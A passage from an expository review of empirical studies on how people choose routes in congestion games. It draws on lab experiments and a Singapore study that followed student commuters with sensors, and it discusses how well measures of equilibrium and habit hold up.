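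Players varied widely around these averages. In one session that Gisches and Rapoport call typical, one player used a single route throughout each network, while four others switched routes in almost every round on both.

### What loads alone can't show

In experiments with other delays and payoffs, some people also didn't settle. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) uses data from 15 people who chose routes for 160 rounds with fourth-power delays, and reports that several changed their habits substantially. Learning from past trips may explain much of this variation. In *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026), a day-to-day learning model accounts for most of the variation in loads when travellers commit to a route before leaving, but fits poorly when they receive information on the way.

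Loads can stay steady even when players switch routes every round. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes 24 pairs who repeatedly chose between two routes. The first paid 300 to a player alone on it and nothing to either player if both used it, while the second paid −100 to a player alone and −200 to each if shared. The first route is best in any single round, so myopic players would both take it and earn nothing. Some pairs instead learned to take turns on the first route, so both players switched every round while the load on each route stayed at one. Each player then earned an average of 100 per round. None of the myopic rules allows this cooperation, because it requires players to look beyond the next round.

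Advice can also help people make different choices. *Volatile Decision Dynamics* repeats the Bonn experiment with more rounds and conditions. Switching and fluctuations rose when the equilibrium moved over time, but personal recommendations almost fully offset the increase.

In all of these experiments everyone chose in every round, so they don't show whether people would settle if only a few could revise at a time. The switching rates that Qi and colleagues measured suggest they might not. If one randomly chosen player could revise per round and switched at those rates, the standard deviation of the loads would fall only from about 1.9 to 1.5. But people might switch less often if they knew that nobody else could move.

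### Commuters in Singapore

In real traffic, researchers rarely know the delay functions, the alternatives each driver considered or when each driver last reconsidered their choice. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) came unusually close to having this information by following individual commuters. It used data from 15,875 Singapore students who carried sensors for up to four consecutive days. The sensors recorded their locations every 13 seconds, which made it possible to reconstruct each student's morning trip to school.

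To measure how far students were from equilibrium, Monnot and colleagues grouped those who lived within about 400 metres of one another, went to the same school, left within the same 20 minutes and used the same kind of transport, public or private. A student's "imitation-regret" is how much longer their trip took than that of the fastest student in their group. Excluding the fastest students, whose regret is zero, the median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on trips averaging about 29 minutes. About 95% of students had a regret of at most 22 minutes.

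This measure can be too low or too high. It misses faster routes that nobody in the group took, so low regret is necessary for equilibrium but not sufficient. It also counts luck as regret, since two students on the same route may have different waits or traffic lights. If two students took the same route and their times varied independently with a standard deviation of about five minutes, the slower one's median regret would be about the size that Monnot and colleagues observed. An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), notes that sensor errors sometimes produce arbitrarily large regrets.

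Monnot and colleagues also found 230 groups with the same members on at least two days. In 113 of them (49%), the same student was fastest every time, which they interpret as a degree of consistency. But the groups were small, averaging fewer than two and a half trips each in the filtered data. For a pair of students observed on two days, the same student would be fastest both times half the time by chance.

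The evidence on habits is stronger. Of the 9,352 Singapore students with at least two recorded trips, 62% used the same main form of transport every morning, and about 94% of those students kept to the same route. In each round of the Bonn experiment, about a quarter of participants changed roads. The students therefore switched routes far less often, and the data rule out a two-cycle in which most of them change routes every day.

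Students may keep the same route because they have reached a Nash equilibrium or out of habit, and some may have only one practical route. About 57% used public transport, and bus and train passengers have few ways to respond to the previous day's traffic. Since the sensors recorded at most four days in one week, the data can't show how students first chose their routes or how they would adjust after a change to the network.

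Data on roads rather than people show even less about individual choices. Monnot and colleagues describe work on Eastern Massachusetts that used average speeds on road segments to estimate drivers' costs and travel demand, and put total travel cost at about 1.5 times the optimum. Those data don't identify individual drivers, so steady traffic on a road could come from the same drivers every day or different ones.
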